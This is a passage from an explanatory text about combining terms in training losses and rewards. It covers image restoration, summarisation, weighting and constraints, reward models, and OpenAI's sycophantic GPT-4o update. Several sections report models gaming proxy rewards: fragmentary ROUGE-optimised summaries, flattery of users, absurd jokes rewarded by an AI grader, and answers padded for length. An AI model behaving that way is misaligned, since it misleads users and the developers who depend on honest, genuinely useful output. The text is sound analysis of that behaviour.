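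A distortion measure can avoid the conflict in one setting, where black and white pixels are equally common and the restorer picks whichever is likelier. The symmetry can then keep the two colours in balance. Blau and Michaeli show that when the input leaves the original uncertain and there is a single best restorer, some arbitrarily small change in the mix of images breaks such a balance, so designers can't rely on it for a loss that has to work on many kinds of picture.

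They also show that, for squared error, perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, a drop of about 3 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio. A restorer can achieve perfect quality at twice the lowest error by picking at random from the originals that fit the input, according to their probabilities. For the pixel that is equally likely to be black or white, that means choosing 0 or 255 with equal probability, which gives an expected squared error of 32,513, twice that of answering grey.

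Making restored output realistic often less than doubles the squared error. If a signal and the noise that hides it follow bell curves of equal spread, the restorer with the lowest squared error produces output that varies less than the signal. Stretching that output to match the signal's spread raises the error by only 17%. In data compression, however, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* that perfect realism exactly doubles the squared error at any given file size.

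The theorem describes a limit, and a poor restorer can improve both accuracy and naturalness before reaching it. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution methods using six measures of distortion. No method was both highly accurate and highly natural, whichever measure they used, although the tradeoff tended to be weaker for measures that capture an image's content.

Changing the weights in a summed loss can move a model along the curve between accuracy and realism. Blau and Michaeli trained models to restore images of digits using squared error plus an adversarial term, which they weighted from 0 to 0.3. As the weight rose, the results went from blurry but accurate to sharp but inaccurate. Yan and colleagues found that a weight large enough to give realistic images raised squared error more than necessary. To avoid balancing the two terms in one sum, they trained a compressor on squared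 error alone, then froze it and trained a new decompressor on an adversarial term alone. They also gave the discriminator the compressed file, so that the decompressor's output had to depend on that file.

### Invented detail

A restorer that produces natural images from incomplete information has to make up some of the detail. This hardly matters in a holiday photograph, but in a medical scan the made-up detail could look like a tumour. Ledig and colleagues warned in the SRGAN paper that such methods might be less suitable for medicine or surveillance.

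*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* gives examples from scans that track a radioactive tracer through the body. In one, denoising software created lesions that the patient did not have. Such software may also remove a real lesion if healthy tissue is the more common explanation for what the scanner recorded.

The usual measures are poor at catching invented structures. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) reports that on brain scans and industrial inspection photographs, three standard measures, including PSNR and a feature-based one, gave better scores to images with invented structures than to slightly blurred but correct ones. People also find them hard to identify. When two experts marked the invented regions in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

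Software can detect invented details that contradict the input by degrading the restored image again and comparing the result with what the scanner recorded. This check misses invented details that are consistent with the input. For example, if a small spot disappears when an image shrinks, pictures with and without the spot both pass. Kim and colleagues point out that detecting these details requires the true image or knowledge of the subject.

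A demand for realism can also make a restorer unstable. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) studied restorers that always give the same output for the same input. For its outputs to look natural and fit the inputs, such a restorer has to reproduce the full variety of possible originals, which it can do only by giving very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Ohayon and colleagues proved that this sensitivity grows without limit as the restorer approaches perfection in both respects, and showed that an attacker could exploit it to change an automatic decision based on the image.

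Blur also carries risks. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* notes that too much smoothing can imitate a sign of cancer in one part of the prostate and hide subtle signs in another. Sharper reconstruction can also help doctors. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, all three readers rated the super-resolution images higher for showing tumours that had spread to the brain, though the preference was statistically significant for only one reader. The right balance between smoothness and sharpness depends on which mistakes do more harm in a particular use, so someone who knows that use has to choose it.

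### Restoration losses in 2026

Designers now use many more terms than SRGAN's two. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 31 teams enlarged the same 100 photographs. One track ranked the teams by PSNR, and the other by a sum of six automatic measures of appearance.

The trade-off was stark for most of the leading teams. Those that came second to ninth for appearance took the bottom eight places for accuracy. But Samsung's camera team won both tracks. Different teams had won the two tracks the year before, according to *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (x4)*. Chen and colleagues do not state whether Samsung used the same model for both tracks in 2026. If it did, the other teams must have been well short of the theoretical limit.

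The team that placed second for appearance trained on a loss with eight terms, weighted from 0.5 to 5. Five of these terms were among the six measures that counted towards the contest score, and Samsung's team added terms for all six. Because both teams trained on measures used to score them, their scores are weaker evidence of how good the images look than they would be for a model trained without those measures.

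The third-placed team, from the phone maker Honor, added a term to raise one of the six measures. The term did raise it, but it could also introduce false textures and fine-grained artefacts, and the team found that images looked more natural without it. An added term is itself a proxy, so optimising it can fail in the same way as optimising the original loss.

In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) built a loss term for invented detail in restored images. They asked 200 people to compare 540 restored images with the originals and rate how much had been lost, altered or made up. Among existing measures, the highest rank correlation with these ratings was only 0.28, and PSNR's was 0.16. The researchers then had an AI model write questions about the content of each image and its original, and checked whether the same answers fitted both. The resulting score correlated at 0.62 with people's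 ratings, but it took 101 seconds per image, far too slow for training. A small network trained to predict the score took 17 milliseconds per image and reached a correlation of 0.66.

Ryou and colleagues used this fast predictor as an extra loss term to fine-tune an existing restorer. Penalising only invented detail would favour blur, since a blurred image adds very little, so they also included a term for visual quality. The restorer improved on every reported measure on two sets of test images. On one set, PSNR rose from 23.77 to 24.29, and the quality score also rose. The original restorer was evidently some distance from the Pareto front, so better terms could improve both the accuracy and the appearance of its images.

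With the new term, the fast predictor's estimate of invented detail fell by 0.29 on that set, but the slow score it was supposed to predict fell by only 0.07. The term helped, but most of the apparent improvement was specific to the predictor, and a designer who checked only the predictor would have overestimated the gain about fourfold.

### Summaries trained on word overlap

Adding a term can also offset the effects of a badly chosen reward. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained models to summarise news articles. The standard automatic measure for this task is ROUGE, which compares a summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the words the two share, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order.

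The researchers began with a model trained with cross-entropy to imitate the human summaries. They then used reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE-L. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words from its probabilities and another by always choosing the most likely word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other and less probable if it scored lower.

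They also trained a model on a mixture of the two losses:

L = 0.9984 × L(ROUGE) + 0.0016 × L(cross-entropy)

Human judges rated the summaries of 100 articles for readability and coverage of the important points, both on a scale from 1 to 10. Five judges rated each summary without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
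| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the best ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries, which often ended in fragments. One contained "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the other two models' summaries of the same article. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with the human one, so a fragment can raise the score even if it makes no sense. When the researchers instead used ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

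The mixed loss recovered the lost readability, and judges scored its summaries slightly higher than those from cross-entropy alone, although the paper gives no margin of error for the difference. Cross-entropy penalises fragments because people rarely write them in summaries, and the ROUGE term still rewards covering the same content. However, the mixed model lost nearly half of the gain in ROUGE-1. Chatbot developers similarly use a KL penalty to keep a model's writing close to that of its starting version while it is trained to increase its reward.

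### Penalties for side effects

The terms so far cover qualities that somebody thought to measure. A side-effect penalty is an attempt to cover what the designer forgot. It charges the system for changing anything beyond its task:

L = L(task) + β × (amount of change)

In the earlier example, a robot has to move a mug without breaking anything. Its designer could add a term for the vase on the table, another for the laptop and another for the cat, and would still miss something. A general penalty for disturbing the room would protect all of them without the designer having to list them.

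Suppose the plant breeder uses such a penalty, selecting for sugar but subtracting β for every unit by which sugar, aroma or firmness moves from its starting value of 3, in either direction. If β is above 1, the penalty on each extra unit of sugar exceeds the gain, so the plant's worth stays at 9. If β is between about 0.35 and 1, selection uses up the spare resources, raising sugar to 5.48 and leaving aroma and firmness at 3, so the plant is worth 11.48. If β is lower, aroma and firmness fall, and at 0.1 the plant ends up worth about 8.4, less than at the start. The breeder can calculate the range in which the penalty works well only by knowing the plant's budget.

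Even in that range, the plant never reaches 12, because the penalty also discourages raising aroma and firmness from 3 to 4. A general penalty applies to improvements as well as damage, since the designer hasn't specified which changes are good.

The amount of change is also hard to define. A count of moved objects would penalise a robot more for tidying a bookshelf than for knocking over a vase. If the designer gives the vase extra importance, they are again listing the things that matter. Counting every physical difference doesn't solve this, because the robot stirs the air whenever it moves.

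Finally, the designer has to choose what to compare the outcome with. If the penalty compares the room with how it looked at the start, it includes changes that people make, and training can favour a robot that stops them from clearing the table. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem, but then the penalty can count the benefits of the task as side effects. If a robot brings a patient medicine, for example, the penalty would cover everything the patient does after recovering, unless the designer exempted it.

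## Setting the weights between terms

A loss can include everything people care about and still give a bad result if its weights are wrong. In the plant example, where people value the sum of sugar, aroma and firmness, equal weights led to the best possible plant, (4, 4, 4), worth 12. If the breeder weights sugar, aroma and firmness 3:1:1, selection ends at about (6.27, 2.09, 2.09), worth 10.44. With weights of 10:1:1, it ends at about (6.86, 0.69, 0.69), worth 8.23. That is less than the 9 the plant was worth before selection began, and less than the 9.80 the breeder got by leaving firmness out of the loss and weighting sugar and aroma equally.

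Modest errors in the weights do little harm in this example. With weights of 1.5:1:1, the plant is still worth 11.76, and selection leaves the plant worse than it was at the start only when the weight on sugar exceeds about 6.

### Choosing a point on the Pareto front

The plants that these weights produce all lie on the Pareto front. Each uses its whole budget, so it can improve in one quality only by getting worse in another.

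Measuring the plants cannot show which point on the front is best. Weights of 3:1:1 suit people who would give up three units of aroma for one of sugar, but not people who value the three qualities equally. The first group would be happiest with the plant that has 6.27 units of sugar. Selection stops there because giving up a little sugar would free enough resources for three times as much aroma, which matches the exchange rate in the weights.

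Setting weights is therefore a judgement about how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. The breeder can ask tasters, but they disagree, and a company that ships the fruit would put more weight on firmness than any taster would. Choosing between accurate and natural-looking images requires the same sort of judgement. Leaving every weight at 1 is also a judgement, because it still selects a point on the front.

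### Outcomes that no weights select

Some points on a Pareto front do not maximise any weighted sum with positive weights. Suppose a breeder has three varieties, scored out of ten for sweetness and aroma. They score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of them beats another on both qualities, so all three are on the front, and many people would prefer to eat the balanced one. With positive weights a and b, the weighted sums are 10a, 10b and 4a + 4b. The larger of 10a and 10b is at least 5a + 5b, so one of the extreme varieties always wins. A rule that requires a score of at least 3 for each quality selects the balanced variety.

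On a graph, the straight line between the two extreme varieties passes through (5, 5). The balanced variety lies inside that line, in a dent in the front. Weighted sums can select every point on a front that bulges outwards, as the plant's does, but they cannot select the points in a dent. If the balanced variety had scored (6, 6), equal weights would have selected it.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in real data. The researchers trained a very small model to predict the torque, or turning force, of three robot arms from their positions and movements. They fitted it 100,000 times, with different random weights on the three prediction errors each time. The results clustered at the corners and along some edges of the front, where the model did well on one or two arms and badly on the rest. Two methods designed for several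 objectives found balanced solutions in the middle that none of the random weightings had reached.

The model was deliberately small and had to represent everything it used about the arms with a single internal number, so the three tasks competed for it. Hu and colleagues point out that a wide enough network can fit all the tasks at once, in which case the front shrinks to a single point and any weights lead to it. Their theorems cover only simple linear networks, so they don't show how often larger models have fronts with dents that matter.

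A designer can also fill in a dent by choosing at random between two models. For example, tossing a coin between the varieties that score (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives an average of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both measures. That would satisfy a factory that blends the juice, but a shopper would still get a berry with either no aroma or no sweetness.

### Requirements in place of weights

The rule "at least 3 of each" is a constraint, which sets a level that the outcome must reach, whatever that does to the rest of the loss. In the plant example, a constraint can protect the breeder from bad weights. If the weights are 10:1:1 but the breeder also requires aroma and firmness to stay at 3 or more, selection ends at (5.48, 3, 3), worth 11.48 instead of 8.23.

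Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use constraints for anything non-negotiable. The common practice is to add the requirement to the loss as a penalty with a fixed weight, and they give an example in which no such weight works. The task loss is cos x, where x lies between 0 and π/2, and sin x must not exceed some limit, say 0.5. The best permitted value is x = π/6, or about 0.52, where the task loss is 0.87. Suppose the designer minimises this sum instead:

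cos x + c sin x

For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 but the task loss has risen to 1. The minimum jumps from one extreme to the other as c passes 1, so no value of c gives the right answer.

One way to impose a constraint is to let training adjust the weight. After each step, the procedure updates it by this rule:

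new weight = old weight + step size × (measured value − limit)

The weight rises while the measured value is above the limit and falls while it is below, but it can't fall below zero. If the measured value is 0.8, the limit 0.5 and the step size 0.1, the weight rises by 0.03. On the cosine example, the plain version of this rule never settles, but a version with damping found the right answer at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tested.

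Ramirez and colleagues also compared fixed and adjustable weights on a task with two categories, where the model's average predicted probability for one category had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or higher. With the adjustable weight, 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid brought the average to 70%. Accuracy in those runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, but each try takes a full training run. In another of their examples, the designer wants to remove half of a network's adjustable numbers, and finding a suitable penalty by trial and error takes seven runs.

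Constraints are also easier for outsiders to check. If a company requires the gap in error rates between two groups to stay below 2%, anyone with the data can test whether it does, and raising the limit to 4% is a visible decision. Lowering the weight on a fairness penalty could have the same effect but would look like routine tuning.

Weights suit qualities that people are willing to trade off and that have no cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable. Flavour is one example, since a slightly less aromatic berry is only slightly worse. A constraint may suit firmness better if berries below a certain level arrive as pulp. A constraint gives no credit for exceeding the required level, so it would be a poor way to pursue flavour. It can also be impossible to meet. A breeder who demanded at least 5 units each of aroma and firmness would need 50 units of resources for those two, but the plant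 has only 48. A model that meets a constraint on its training data may also break it on new data, though a penalty has the same weakness.

### When the written weights are not the real ones

A term's influence depends on its units as well as its weight. If the breeder recorded sugar in units a tenth of the size, every sugar figure would be ten times larger. Equal weights would then act like weights of 10:1:1, and the plant would be worth 8.23.

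In reinforcement learning, the spread of a reward can matter more than its size. GRPO, a common method, has the model write several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's spread. When several rewards are added together, one that barely differs between answers therefore has little effect on the result. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes rescaling each reward by its own spread before adding them, so that the less variable ones also influence training.

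Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that adding rewards before rescaling them also loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 0 or 1, and one answer earns nothing. GRPO's rescaled scores are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both, so training encourages an answer that meets both aims no more strongly than one that meets a single aim. Rescaling the rewards separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the better answer earns both.

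An easy reward can dominate a hard one even when each is rescaled separately. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping it within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The length limit is much easier to meet. A small model earned nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, while its reward for correctness fell at first.

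The obvious remedy is to lower the weight on length. With a larger model, the researchers cut it from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, these cuts changed the share of over-long answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

Changing the rule worked better than changing the weight. When an answer could earn the length reward only if it was also correct, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before this training, the model had scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. So the original pair of rewards had shortened answers but lowered accuracy, and the new rule gave up a little of that brevity and raised accuracy above its level before training. Liu and colleagues also found that the length weight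 had a steadier effect under the new rule.

Overlapping terms also distort the weights. If a breeder adds up readings from three sugar meters and one aroma test, sugar counts three times. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a model learning to use software tools, with four rewards that tended to rise and fall together. The overlap accounted for 57% of the variance of the combined signal.

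Their correction removes the overlap between the rewards before applying the weights. It raised the combined reward in training by almost 4% compared with GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, but accuracy on new examples was slightly lower. In a mathematics task, the rewards for correctness and formatting were nearly identical, so removing the overlap gave the formatting reward a negative weight. The model then learned to format its answers badly, and the average formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Olaleye and colleagues had predicted this reversal, which happens with weights of 1 and 0.3 whenever the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55.

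### Do elaborate weighting methods help?

Terms can also conflict during training, even if some later model would do well on all of them. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers. Term A falls fastest when they move in the direction (5, 1), and term B falls fastest when they move in the direction (−1, 1). Moving them in the summed direction, (4, 2), lowers A but raises B.

*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, divides the many methods for such cases into those that rebalance the losses and those that rebalance their gradients, the slopes that training follows. One of the oldest, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, looks for a direction that improves every term. In this example, it gives B five times the weight of A for that step and moves in the direction (0, 1), which lowers both, although progress on A is much slower. It was one of the methods that found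 balanced solutions for the robot arms. Most such methods have to compute a separate gradient for every term, which takes more time and memory.

Several large comparisons suggest that complex methods for balancing losses are seldom worth the extra work. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Kurin, De Palma and colleagues added the losses without weights. Combined with standard techniques against overfitting and unstable training, this plain sum matched or beat the complex methods. The researchers' analysis suggests that many of those methods work partly by limiting overfitting, which a designer can do by simpler means. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reports similar results across language and vision tasks, using sums with well-chosen weights. It also warns that earlier studies may have favoured the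 new methods by comparing them with badly tuned sums.

These results and the robot-arm experiment can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A dent in the front matters most when a model is too small for its tasks, and the models in the large comparisons may have had more capacity than they needed. Hu and colleagues accept the practical findings but say that no theory yet explains them.

Finding good weights still takes a lot of compute. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a designer can fix one and vary the rest. For a loss with eight terms, like the one from the super-resolution contest, trying every combination of five values for the other seven weights would take 78,125 training runs. *AutoScale* (2025) also reports that plain weighted sums do as well as the alternatives or better, and describes finding the weights efficiently as a major open problem. It seems sensible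 to begin with a plain sum, put the terms on similar scales and tune a few weights. If every setting sacrifices one quality or another, a constraint or a specialised method is worth trying.

### Weighting during training or afterwards

Even when a designer knows the right weights, using them in training can be a mistake. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studied models that diagnose chest X-rays. A missed case of pneumonia can be fatal, while a false alarm is usually an inconvenience. If a hospital decides that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the usual approach is to multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99 during training.

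The economists also trained the same kind of network with ordinary, unweighted cross-entropy and applied the weights to its predictions afterwards. They judged both models by the weighted loss, which the first model had been trained to minimise. Over five runs, the model trained with weights had an average weighted loss of 0.805. The model trained without them averaged 0.749, about 7% lower, and its loss was lower after every pass through the data in every run.

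The explanation starts with what weighting does to a prediction. If the true probability of a diagnosis is q and its weight is w, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is

p = wq / (sum of wq over all possible diagnoses)

The prediction is the probability the diagnosis would have if every case of it appeared w times in the data, where w is its weight. If pneumonia has weight 99, no pneumonia has weight 1, and the true probability of pneumonia is q, the prediction is 99q / (99q + 1 − q). A true probability of 0.05 gives a prediction of 0.84, and a true probability of 0.5 gives 0.99.

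A patient with an even chance of pneumonia is ten times as likely to have it as a patient with a 5% chance. With weights of 99 to 1, the loss leads the model to give both a high score, so learning to tell them apart lowers the loss only a little. Suppose the two kinds of patient are equally common, and the model can't yet distinguish them, so it gives them all the best prediction for their average probability of 27.5%. Learning to separate them would lower the loss more than ten times as much with equal weights as with 99 to 1, if the weights have the same total in both cases. Multiplying all the weights by a constant wouldn't help, because designers would normally offset it with a smaller step size.

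Autor and colleagues describe the model as both learning what an X-ray shows and choosing what to report. The weights give the right incentive for the choice but weaken the incentive to learn. When trained without weights, the model only has to learn to estimate q as well as it can, and the formula then turns q into the prediction the hospital needs. If the hospital later decides that 50 to 1 is the right ratio, it can change the formula without retraining the model.

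The table gives the average weighted loss over five runs for all seven of the comparisons. Lower is better.

| What the weights emphasised | Weighted during training | Weighted afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
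| Rarer X-ray diagnoses, in proportion to rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% |
| Cats, among 10 kinds of image | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees, among 100 kinds of image | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

In every row except infiltration, the worst run with weights applied after training beat the best run with weights applied during training. The effect on final decisions was smaller, because a better probability doesn't always change the diagnosis. The average score for correct decisions, which counted costly mistakes more heavily, rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

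The result is limited to classification, where a simple formula can apply the weights afterwards. There is no similarly simple way to adjust a finished image or essay for a different balance of qualities. Earlier work by some of the same economists on models with only two possible answers found much smaller effects. Six of the seven comparisons used a ratio of 99 to 1, and milder weights distort predictions less. At 2 to 1, a probability of 0.05 becomes only 0.10, and 0.5 becomes 0.67. The theory also allows weighted training to be better in some cases, because it strengthens the incentive to learn about extreme probabilities.

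Nor should a hospital simply ignore the weights. On pneumonia, weighted training did much better than unweighted training whose predictions nobody adjusted.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots learn from many rewards at once, and a new one can upset the balance between the others. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update because it flattered users, and published two accounts of what happened.

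OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that during reinforcement learning the company scores each response with a set of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

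Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the main signal, but 5 points higher on a signal from users. If the users' signal has a weight of 0.15, the flattering answer gains 0.75 points and loses 2, so the honest answer scores higher overall. If two more signals with the same weight favour agreeable answers as much, the flattering answer gains 2.25 points and scores higher, even though the main signal's weight hasn't changed. Testing any one of the new signals alone would not have revealed the problem.

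OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

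Before release, the automatic evaluations were positive, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results instead, which it later called the wrong decision.

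Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let some users try new models early.

The role of the weights is unclear from the accounts. OpenAI published neither the weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. If Lowe is right, a smaller weight would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

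### A scoring rubric for jokes

It can be hard to tell a bad weight from a bad term. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which a small language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote jokes and a larger one, GPT-4.1, scored them. At first GPT-4.1 scored only how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. The experimenters then switched to a more detailed rubric that also gave points for originality.

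The scores climbed steadily while the jokes turned into strings of absurdities. Qwen learned to add "bonus jokes", which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One that ended with a tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. The post concludes that originality was "way overweighted", which makes sense, since a random string of events is nearly always original.

But changing the weight didn't fix the jokes. In another run, GPT-4.1 was told to consider originality when giving a single score for humour. The winning joke involved a talking cat, a wizard, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and a union of mice. When a reader asked a different model for an honest opinion, it rated the joke 3 out of 10 and called it disjointed. GPT-4.1's humour score was itself a poor proxy for how funny a joke is, and no weight on originality could correct that.

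The same reader suggested removing originality from the score and giving zero to any joke that already existed. Originality would then be a constraint, so a joke could no longer earn extra points for being stranger. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes loosely repeating the experiment, this time multiplying a score for humour by a score for relevance to a given topic. Multiplication also favours balance. Of the three strawberry varieties, it would pick the one that scored (4, 4), since 4 × 4 is 16 and 10 × 0 is 0. The jokes were quite different, but the task had also changed, so the multiplication may not be the reason.

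## Learning the measure from human ratings and deciding how far to optimise it

Most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier, though nobody can write a formula for how funny a joke is. A designer can collect such choices and train a model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model scores outputs by how much people would probably like them, and the designer can then train a second model to write jokes that score well. Google's bakers needed a taster for every cookie rating, but a reward model can score millions of outputs that nobody has seen.

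The score is still a proxy. If a model trains against it for too long, its scores can keep rising while people like its output less and less, so the designer also has to decide when to stop training.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a breeder gives tasters two strawberries at a time and asks which they prefer. Two tasters may use a ten-point scale quite differently, but both can answer that question. To turn the answers into scores, the breeder can use the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each berry a score r and assumes that

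P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If berry A has a score of 2 and berry B has a score of 1, the probability that a taster prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73. With equal scores it is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 points it is 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and you can't tell from a score of 5 alone whether a berry is good.

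For a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same prompt. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of probabilities for the next word. Its loss is cross-entropy, with the person's choice as the correct label. If it scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other, and the change is largest when the prediction is badly wrong. The designer then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward.

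### What people's choices bring with them

A reward model can learn to score qualities that nobody listed, such as tact or a joke's timing, while a hand-written loss would need a term for each. But the reward model combines truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities into one number, and Wang and colleagues point out that very different answers can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument that resembles one may score alike, and the fabricated argument may be easier to produce.

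Raters also make mistakes. Random errors tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but shared biases do not. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores the longer answer log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. More comparisons would only make the estimate of this gap more precise, and the chatbot could raise its score by padding its answers.

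Wang and colleagues include length, an authoritative tone, tidy formatting and agreement with the user among the features that models exploit in this way. The flattering GPT-4o update is a well-known example of agreement with the user. Raters also can't penalise errors they don't notice, so a confident wrong answer may be rated above a hesitant correct one.

A reward model can overrate length even if raters don't favour length for its own sake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suggest two ways this could happen. Longer answers in the training data may be better because they contain more information, so adding words without information would also raise the score. Or extra length may improve answers, but only up to a length that no answer in the training data reached. In other experiments, the researchers had seen chatbots give very long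 answers when people would have preferred short ones.

### AI graders and rubrics

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often use an AI model to compare responses instead. Wang and colleagues warn that this replaces people's values with another model's approximation of them. The chatbot then learns to produce responses that the judging model rates highly, even when those ratings reflect the model's blind spots or its preference for certain wording.

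A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. An answer about chest pain might earn 5 points for advising emergency help and 3 for asking about current medicines, and lose 8 for inventing a dose. The AI grader decides which items apply and adds up the points. Narrow questions are easier to check than "Is this a good answer?", and the designer can see where a score came from. But the total is a weighted sum, so a missing item or a bad weight can do the same damage as in any other loss.

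Rubric-like scores have so far seemed more useful for judging outputs than for training. The question-based score of Ryou and colleagues agreed well with people's judgments, but training against a fast approximation of it helped much less than the approximate scores indicated. The AI-graded jokes became absurd once originality counted towards the score.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues that a grader should only estimate the probability that an answer is acceptable, and that a separate rule should account for how bad each mistake is. Suppose showing an acceptable answer gains 1 point, showing an unacceptable one loses 4, and writing a new answer loses 0.1. If an answer has probability q of being acceptable, showing it is worth q − 4(1 − q) points on average, which is better than writing a new one when q is above 0.78. If the company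 later decides that a bad answer should lose 9 points, the threshold rises to 0.89 and the grader needs no retraining.

This extends the finding of Autor and colleagues on chest X-rays to cases where the designer doesn't yet know which mistakes will matter most. Gans's proof requires that weighting mistakes by their importance during training makes learning less worthwhile for the grader, and some common choices of weights don't meet that condition. The advice also assumes that people will use the probabilities well. A hurried doctor who ignores a table of probabilities might do better with a grader that has the trade-off between mistakes built in.

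### Best-of-n and the amount of optimisation

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. A chatbot writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. OpenAI tried this with WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the system could visit many more websites in 64 attempts.

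Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting version:

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x))

Here p₀(x) is the probability of output x at the start, and p(x) is its probability now. If a model once gave two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that hasn't changed has a KL divergence of 0.

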